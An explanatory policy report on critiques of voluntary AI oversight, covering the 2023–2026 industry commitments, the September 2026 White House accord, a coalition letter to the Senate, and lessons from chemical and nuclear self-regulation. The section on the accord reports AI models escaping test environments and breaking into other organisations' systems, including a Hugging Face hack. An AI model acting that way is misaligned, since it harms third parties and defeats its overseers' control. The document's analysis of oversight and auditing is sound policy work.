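# Civil-society critiques of voluntary AI oversight and the case for independent testing, transparency and enforceable safeguards

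## The voluntary commitments and what their critics demand

Under voluntary oversight of artificial intelligence, the companies that build AI models decide for themselves how to test and control them, and make public promises that no law requires. This has been a mainstay of US federal policy since July 2023, when the Biden administration gathered a first set of pledges from seven companies. Sixteen companies made a second set at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six companies made a third on 29 September 2026, in a two-page accord signed with President Trump at the White House.

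Since the first round of voluntary commitments, consumer, civil-rights, digital-rights and AI-safety organisations have objected to relying on them. They want independent testing of the systems, public results and rules backed by penalties. The dispute has narrowed since 2023 because the companies have now accepted outside auditors in principle. The two sides still disagree about who sets the standard for an audit, who sees the findings and what happens to a company that fails.

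### Testing, disclosure and enforcement

In this debate, a developer is a company that trains an AI model and releases it or uses it internally. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; laws define the term with thresholds, such as the amount of computing used in training. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no law requires and that carries no set penalty if broken. Breaking one can still carry legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company whose public promises deceive its customers. But the agency would first have to choose to bring a case, and then show that the promise was specific enough to mislead anyone.

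A policy can provide for testing, disclosure or enforcement without the other two, but people who argue about AI oversight often fail to distinguish between them.

Testing means finding out what a model can do, or whether the controls around it work. Developers do much of it themselves. Testing by people outside the company is called third-party assessment, a broad term that covers everything from a hobbyist's experiments to months of study on the company's premises. An audit is a narrower kind of assessment in which outsiders check the company or its system against stated criteria and report a finding. A researcher who gets a chatbot to give a teenager dangerous diet advice has assessed the chatbot but not audited it, because no one set criteria for passing beforehand.

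How much an assessor can find depends on access. With black-box access, the assessor can only put questions to the model and read the answers. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, its training and the company's records. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and has continuing access to its models and records. Some proposals also provide for independent verification organisations, which are legally recognised bodies that check models or systems against set requirements. Researchers who test released products without an invitation ask for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from account bans and lawsuits.

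Disclosure means giving safety information to the public or a regulator. A disclosure law requires developers to do this, but it does not necessarily require anyone to check the information. A company can test thoroughly without publishing anything, or publish long accounts of tests that no outsider has seen.

An enforceable safeguard is a required protection that a regulator, a court or an injured person can compel, with a penalty if the company fails to comply. In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A weak federal rule that preempts stronger state rules can leave the public with less enforcement than before.

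### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House in July 2023. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks, a practice called red-teaming, and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws after release. They also promised to publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, and to share safety information with governments and one another. The remaining promises were to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, mark AI-generated content so that people could recognise it, fund research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems like cancer and climate change.

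These pledges covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies meant them to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. The companies named no outside body to check their compliance and no consequence for breaking the pledges. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed up that September. Three years later, Congress was still at an impasse on AI legislation, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

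The second round of commitments covered fewer dangers in more detail. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The signatories included American firms as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

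A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typically the developer first names a danger, such as a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, a level of ability at which the risk would become intolerable without extra protection. Its staff test models against that threshold during training and before release. If a model crosses it, the developer is committed to adding stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on what the model will answer. The Seoul signatories also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk back under the threshold.

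That is a serious promise, and it goes further than anything the companies signed in 2023. The provisions on outsiders were looser. Companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, if at all. They also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company judges for itself when those exceptions apply.

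Some developers had written such documents before Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dates the first to September 2023. Four companies joined the original sixteen after the summit, and by March 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is harder to establish whether companies followed their frameworks than whether they published them, because each developer picks the dangers, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and can revise the document.

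### The September 2026 accord

A run of security failures preceded the third round. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from what should have been a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. One of these incidents, a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set off the push for new safety measures. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before that hack. By then, several of the companies' leaders had called for slower development.

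Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the earlier commitments in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

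The signatories promised four layers of control, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). First, each company is to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clause that clearly responds to the summer's incidents. Second, the company empowers an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" makes the same check. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three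 layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Banks use a similar design, and it is a sensible one. The team that runs a control is badly placed to notice when it stops working, so a second team checks it, then an outsider, and then directors who can overrule the managers. A named auditor and a board committee are a real improvement for companies whose commitments to outside testing had used phrases like "as appropriate".

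The weak point in the second and third layers is that the internal team and the outside auditor are both to check whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company. An auditor could truthfully report that a feeble control works as designed, and the accord contains no outside standard for judging whether the control is strong enough. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report that reproduces most of the text, the companies agreed to meet regularly and draw up updated safety standards and best practices themselves.

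The accord provides for testing but also leaves disclosure of the findings to each company's discretion. Under the third and fourth layers, the auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers calls for a report to the public or to a government agency, although the signatories declare that the layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

The accord also does not define "independent", which Desai (2026) attacked as a loophole in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells assessments of this kind, and so has both expertise and a commercial interest in how the term is defined. The dangers the accord names are ones that worry national-security officials. It does not mention discrimination in hiring or lending, fraud, loss of privacy or harm to children, which are central to consumer and civil-rights work, though the words "areas like" allow a company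 to add them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. When asked about misuse, he said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would catch offenders. He did not mention the FTC, which has the clearest power to act when a company breaks a public promise.

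Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the administration's decision to work with AI companies rather than regulate them as a deliberate choice. Trump defended this approach by telling reporters that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get inside. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals from a House task force on AI, and that consensus on new ones remained elusive.

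Johnson's argument is the strongest of these. A legislature that writes detailed technical requirements into a statute risks regulating models that are already out of date. But it can instead order an agency to set and update the requirements, an option Johnson's remark does not address. The argument from complexity is hard to reconcile with the accord, since the six companies had just agreed to let outside evaluators examine their controls.

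Opinion outside government ranged from guarded approval to sarcasm. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The signatories also wrote in the text that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, and that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it.

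The accord had no timetable. That changed on 3 December 2026, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which officials call the Super Intelligence Force and which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out the dates from a White House statement. (SpaceX appears on that list in place of xAI, which is now part of it.)

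| What each company has said it will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Create an in-house group that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring its own minimum standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

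The commitments remain voluntary, and no date is set for finishing an audit. The order of events is also odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the internal minimum standards that an auditor would presumably want to check. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. A company could therefore meet every deadline, and have its directors review its compliance at the end of January, before any auditor had reported any findings. This may be the normal pace of setting up an audit, but without a completion date, outsiders can't tell whether an audit is slow or has stalled.

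### The critics and their first reactions

The critics fall roughly into four camps. Consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen treat AI as a product that can injure or cheat its users. Civil-rights groups such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights worry about automated decisions in jobs, housing, credit and policing. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Public Knowledge focus on privacy, free expression and the market power of large technology firms. AI-safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety worry most about catastrophes, including humans losing control of advanced systems.

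These fears call for different tests. An investigator may need only a hiring tool and a set of matched applications to find out whether the tool rejects older applicants, but testing whether an unreleased model would evade its developer's monitoring requires access inside the company. The camps have also disagreed about priorities. In 2023 many researchers on AI bias argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms already under way, and that it suited companies to have the public focus on distant risks. Both camps nevertheless concluded that voluntary promises are not enough.

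When the White House announced the 2023 pledges, Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said that voluntary safeguards negotiated with companies behind closed doors were not enough. Kak wanted a much wider public debate that would include issues companies would never volunteer to act on because doing so would hurt their business. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, said that history gave little reason to expect tech companies to keep a voluntary pledge. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC was warmer towards the administration, but called on Congress and federal regulators to adopt enforceable rules. All three objected to the lack of enforcement rather than to the promises themselves.

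Three years later, reactions to the accord were similar but put more emphasis on liability, a company's duty to pay for harm it causes. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms of AI was "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers that drives unsafe decisions. Pascal said the companies run that race while the American people bear the consequences. Pascal heads an academic centre rather than a campaign, but shares the campaigners' diagnosis.

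Some critics have gone to court instead of waiting for legislation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack, alleging a breach of California's computer-fraud law. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it is unclear which laws apply to harms from chatbots. A lawsuit is a form of enforcement that needs no new statute, but it comes after the damage, and a court has to decide whether an old law covers a machine that acted without instructions.

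### The letter to the Senate

The critics made their fullest joint statement of demands on 16 September 2026, thirteen days before the accord. Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the US Senate, and to its members, who were working on a framework for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that signed the letter, published it (ARI, 2026).

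A broad range of groups signed the letter. They include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, Public Knowledge and Demand Progress Action, along with four AI-safety groups, the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Common Cause and Issue One, which work on democracy and money in politics, also signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank with a conservative following. The large civil-rights organisations, including the Leadership Conference, the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, did not. Their absence fits the letter's focus on risk from the most advanced models, and it is a reason not to treat the letter as a full account of what civil society wants from AI law.

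The signatories began by writing that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts should have made it clear that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They included a consumer organisation, which would have been unlikely to sign such a statement three years earlier.

Their first demand is that government, not the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI. They argued that companies have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. They added that neither lawmakers nor the public can see whether a company is following good practice, or even its own commitments. The letter cites no particular product or case, so it adds little evidence for these claims. Its demand is clear, though, and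 directly conflicts with the accord, under which the companies write the standards together. The demand also rules out relying on disclosure alone, a compromise that some legislators find attractive. The signatories accepted that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but held that transparency would keep falling short unless Congress paired it with binding federal standards.

The second demand is for "substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations" of advanced models and of how companies develop them. The signatories wanted more evaluation before deployment, both inside and outside the company, and insisted that independent auditing be mandatory. The accord came closer to meeting this demand than any other, since it promises an outside auditor whose work covers controls during training and after release. But the audit is voluntary, so a company can choose a narrow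 brief or end the contract. The signatories called earlier voluntary commitments a step forward, but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

The letter leaves open which agency should write the standards, which models would count as advanced, what the penalty for a breach should be, who would pay the auditors and how much of an audit the public should see. Such gaps are normal in a coalition letter, where every added detail can lose a signature, but much of the difficulty lies in filling them. A law could follow the letter's wording and still produce audits as weak as any under the accord if it let companies pick their auditors and keep the reports private.

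The signatories' third demand was a strong federal floor, meaning a national minimum that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Members of Congress have already tried to preempt state AI rules. Opponents of state rules argue that a developer releases one model to the whole country, and that fifty sets of requirements would be expensive to meet and could contradict one another. A federal floor would leave these problems in place so that states could act when Congress will not. The accord is an agreement between companies and a president, so it does not affect states' power to regulate.

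The letter described all this as a minimum. It said that whistleblower protections and further rules on children's use of chatbots also deserved attention, but left them out of its core demands. That choice focused the letter on who has the power to make rules, in Washington and in the state capitals. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and one of the five individual signatories, has a direct stake in that question because he sponsored the state's RAISE Act, the kind of law on frontier models that a preemptive federal statute could override.

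## The argument from incentives and from other industries

The twenty organisations told the Senate that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. They were relying on an argument about incentives that is much older than AI. According to this argument, even a company that means to keep its promises will feel steady pressure to cut corners, and a voluntary system does little to counter that pressure.

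### Why a company might skip its own tests

Safety work costs money, but the delay is often a bigger burden. While staff test a model and engineers fix the problems they find, the company cannot sell a nearly finished product. Delay hurts more when rivals release often. In ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until his recent resignation, says model generations are weeks apart. At that pace, a company that spends an extra month on testing could lose its lead.

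A rival may skip the work. Outsiders will find it hard to tell, because customers see only the product and what the company publishes about it, and neither shows that a test was skipped. If someone does find out, there is no set penalty for breaking the promise. The careless company may not even bear all the consequences of a resulting accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers rather than just the firm responsible.

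Suppose, using invented figures, that testing a model properly costs a company $50 million, including the cost of delay. If the company skips the tests, there is a 10% chance that outsiders notice, which would cost it $200 million in lost customers and reputation. The expected loss from skipping is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. That is less than the cost of testing, so a company that looks only at the money will skip the tests. The table compares this case with two possible reforms.

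| Invented case | Chance of being noticed | Loss if noticed | Expected loss from skipping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise only | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | Skip |
| Inspection, no fine | 80% | $200 million | $160 million | Test |
| $100 million fine, no inspection | 10% | $300 million | $30 million | Skip |

The fine does so little because the company weighs it by the small chance of being caught. At 10% detection, the fine would have to reach $300 million before skipping testing cost as much as doing it. Without any fine, the two would cost the same at a detection rate of 25%, and with the $100 million fine, at about 17%. Inspection and fines therefore make each other more effective, and a law with heavy penalties but no inspectors could change behaviour very little.

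In the second case, inspection is enough on its own only because customers react when they learn the truth. Under the September 2026 accord, auditors report privately to a board committee, so customers may never find out and that $200 million loss may never happen. The directors could still choose to act on what they are told.

Competition adds another problem. Suppose two companies face the same figures, and $35 million of the $50 million is business that moves to whichever releases first. If both test, neither loses that business and each pays only $15 million, whereas if both skip testing, each faces an expected loss of $20 million. Both would do better if both tested, but each can gain by skipping, whatever the other does. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to want a rule that also binds its rival.

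Some executives have spoken as if they were in that position. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei called on the leading firms to slow down, and that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted to let safety measures catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg instead stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. The calls for a slowdown are weak evidence of what the executives privately believe, because some critics suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of courting investors before their public listings.

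The example leaves out other reasons a company might test. Many people at these companies care about safety for its own sake, and skilled staff can threaten to leave or to speak publicly. That pressure has limits. ABC News also reports that three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and that they blamed "fear and unclear rules" for holding back safety work. Liability could matter more. If skipping the tests also added a 1% chance of a $4 billion court judgment, the expected loss would rise by $40 million, to $60 million, and the company would test even without an inspector or a fine. The argument shows why a company might break a voluntary promise, but because its numbers are invented, it is not evidence of how often real companies do.

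### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers have studied the same problem in the chemical industry, which has better records. The main trade association of US chemical manufacturers created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

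Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered matters like emergency planning and pollution prevention, but did not require companies to cut pollution to any particular level. Companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." AI safety frameworks closely resemble this system, since developers also set their own thresholds and judge their own results.

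*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturers must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The other chemical firms were the comparison group.

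King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Since big plants emit more than small ones, they also estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. However, few firms joined or left after 1990, so that method had few changes in membership to study. The study gives good reason to doubt that membership sped up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed it.

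Industry-wide chemical emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside attention to the firms that had not joined. They also describe how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because the public finds it harder to identify the bad companies when every company has signed the same document. A firm can join to improve its reputation without doing the work the code requires.

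In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to separate the programme's effect from the characteristics of the firms that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants, a harsher finding than King and Lenox's.

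The same two economists then looked at accidents and found the opposite. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) gives a main estimate that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched similar plants with one another, put the reduction at only 0.66 a year. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but both methods show a reduction.

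One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice. Self-regulation would then work best where companies already have their own reasons to be careful. If AI follows the same pattern, critics should expect voluntary promises to do more about embarrassing security failures, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, than about quieter harms, such as bias against job applicants or borrowers that nobody tested for.

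King himself became fairly hopeful about self-regulation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry resisted the findings at first but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining firms that fell short. Members later became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King concluded that an effective programme needs, above all, a way to punish firms that break the agreement, and then an impartial way to identify them.

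But adding an impartial check has not always produced a measurable safety gain. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities before and after the programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005, and found no significant effect on accidents. This does not prove that certification was useless, particularly if members had already reduced accidents, but it is evidence against assuming that outside certification makes an industry safer.

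### Why nuclear operators did better

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US utilities created it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and every utility with a nuclear plant now belongs. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that INPO inspectors were visiting each site every 24 months. The inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its influence partly to numerical grades and to briefings on the inspectors' findings for chief executives.

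Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of this change, treats INPO as a surprising success. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear regulator, agrees, and calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The evidence is still thinner than it is for Responsible Care, because all the utilities joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Reactors also became safer while the government was tightening its own rules.

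INPO had strong backing from the NRC, which licenses and inspects each plant and can fine its owner. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that INPO itself had no legal authority over the utilities and that the industry had not meant it to replace the NRC. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore knew that the NRC might take action against it.

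Financial incentives reinforced the threat. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a plant's INPO rating affects its insurance premium, so a bad inspection costs the owner money even if the public never hears of it. The utilities also believed that one serious accident could destroy them all. They had less reason than most companies to race one another, because government regulation limited competition between them.

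Frontier AI developers have little of this. They compete intensely, and no federal agency can withdraw a licence to run a model because none issues one. Their sense of a shared fate also looks weak. Days after the accord, ABC News found investors and founders in San Francisco upbeat about the government's hands-off approach, despite months of reported security failures. A disaster could change that mood quickly, as Three Mile Island did in the nuclear industry, but it would be a harmful way to create the incentive.

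INPO is also a difficult example for critics who want every finding published, because its reports are confidential. Its defenders say this is one reason it works, since plant staff may speak more freely when their admissions will not be published. The secrecy was tolerable because a regulator could inspect the same plants itself. Private AI audits would be easier to defend if a public agency had a similar right.

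Even this model is under strain. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many newcomers have never built a reactor, and some doubt that a system designed around large conventional plants suits their smaller ones. Meanwhile, Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to reduce government inspections. Reducing oversight because self-regulation has worked could weaken self-regulation, since that oversight may be part of why it worked.

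### The case for self-regulation

Speed is the most obvious of the serious arguments for voluntary oversight. The six companies signed an accord within months of the summer's security failures, while Congress had gone three years without passing a comparable law. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that environmental policy officials also like voluntary programmes because they do not need an act of Congress. A company can also rewrite a test in days when a new kind of failure appears. Changing a test written into statute might take years, though a legislature could avoid this delay by leaving the details to an agency.

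Developers also know things about their models that officials do not. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recognised that no government body could match private industry's operational knowledge of drilling, and it wanted self-policing in addition to firm regulation.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling showed what can go wrong when an industry's own experts write its safety standards. For decades the American Petroleum Institute had both set safety standards for US drilling and lobbied for the companies that had to meet them. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could reach. The government had adopted many of them as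 regulations. The institute also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every company to have a full safety-management system, and the government imposed such a rule only after the spill.

Between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. Geography or working practices may explain part of the difference, but the comparison makes it hard to blame the deaths on drilling alone. The accord lets its six signatories write their own shared standards, so they face the same temptation to set standards that all of them will pass.

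Another argument is that voluntary commitments can lead to law. Companies try out a practice, learn what works and give legislators something tested to copy. Amodei, like Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. Responsible Care moved in that direction when it adopted outside checks. But a voluntary programme can also weaken the demand for law by making the problem look solved. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as a finished job, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

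The Cato Institute has made the broader libertarian case. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argues that society has found better ways to balance the risks of technology than shutting down innovation. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would limit new governance to clear market failures that hold back AI research and adoption, or to cases where uncertainty about the rules prevents important development. (FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision.) Critics of voluntary oversight could accept much of the first condition, because their incentive argument also describes a market failure, in which buyers cannot see whether a product is safe and people who never bought it bear some of the harm. But they would consider that harm reason enough to act, whether or not it slowed adoption.

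Cato's writers do not reject all legislation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. The Senate letter's federal floor would leave that patchwork in place. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) focuses on government power, warning that officials who can punish AI companies without clear limits may also threaten lawful speech. This danger is real when officials have political enemies in the industry. It justifies writing narrow powers and a right of appeal into a law, and it applies equally to informal pressure from a president.

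Rules can also favour the largest firms. Google could easily afford a compliance programme that costs $10 million a year, but the same programme could bankrupt a start-up with $20 million in the bank. Large developers might then support regulation partly because it keeps competitors out. Legislators can reduce this risk by applying the heaviest duties only above a threshold of computing power or revenue. Voluntary standards can also favour large firms, as the new reactor companies' doubts about INPO suggest, and the accord's standards will come from six of the best-funded companies in the field.

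The administration's case rests mainly on growth and on competition with China. Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation. His administration had already cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The order may lower companies' costs, but cancelling the requirement makes it harder to notice when a developer skips a test. Trump has also written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which would make public safety depend on one official's judgment and on what companies chose to tell him.

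Supporters of self-regulation are right that a US law, however quickly passed, would not bind developers in China. King, in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, argues that firms "can regulate where nations cannot" because they operate across borders. But the accord has only American signatories, so it does no more than a US statute would to restrain a Chinese competitor.

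Several commentators want to keep the voluntary system but add firmer safeguards. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The nuclear example supports adding such safeguards more than it supports self-policing alone. Companies would also struggle to enforce the accord themselves because, as King and Lenox note, antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

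### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act already provides some legal backing by banning deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

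The agency used this power against Zoom, the video-call company, in 2020. It alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants access a call, but had kept keys that could have unlocked customers' meetings. Zoom settled without a fine and agreed to a security programme with regular outside assessments. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks the resulting order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many can seek penalties for a first violation.

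It would be easy to prove deception if a developer falsely announced that it had hired an outside auditor, but much harder if it had promised controls that operate "as intended". A developer that openly revises its safety framework before departing from it may not have misled anyone. Deception law therefore makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, and a cautious lawyer will advise a company to use phrases like "as appropriate".

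In the invented example, a deception case would add to the consequences of being noticed but would not make being noticed more likely. The FTC can demand documents once it suspects a problem, but it does not routinely inspect AI developers. Private citizens cannot sue under the federal act.

Deception law also fits poorly when the injured party never relied on the promise. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, and its complaint does not depend on having believed a claim about OpenAI's safety. The FTC can act against unfair practices without a broken promise, but it must then show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

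## Whether companies have kept their promises

A deception case needs evidence that a company broke a promise. The White House set up no system for gathering such evidence when it collected the 2023 pledges, so academics and campaigners have done most of the checking. They usually score a company on what it has published about itself.

### Scores on the 2023 pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed the pledges, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions that followed the original wording. For example, the promise to guard model weights became three questions about whether the company had security practices for the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it.

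A company earned a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team then settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the promises, which rarely specify what would count as keeping them.

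The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise. Every company also reported what its models could do, but companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway.

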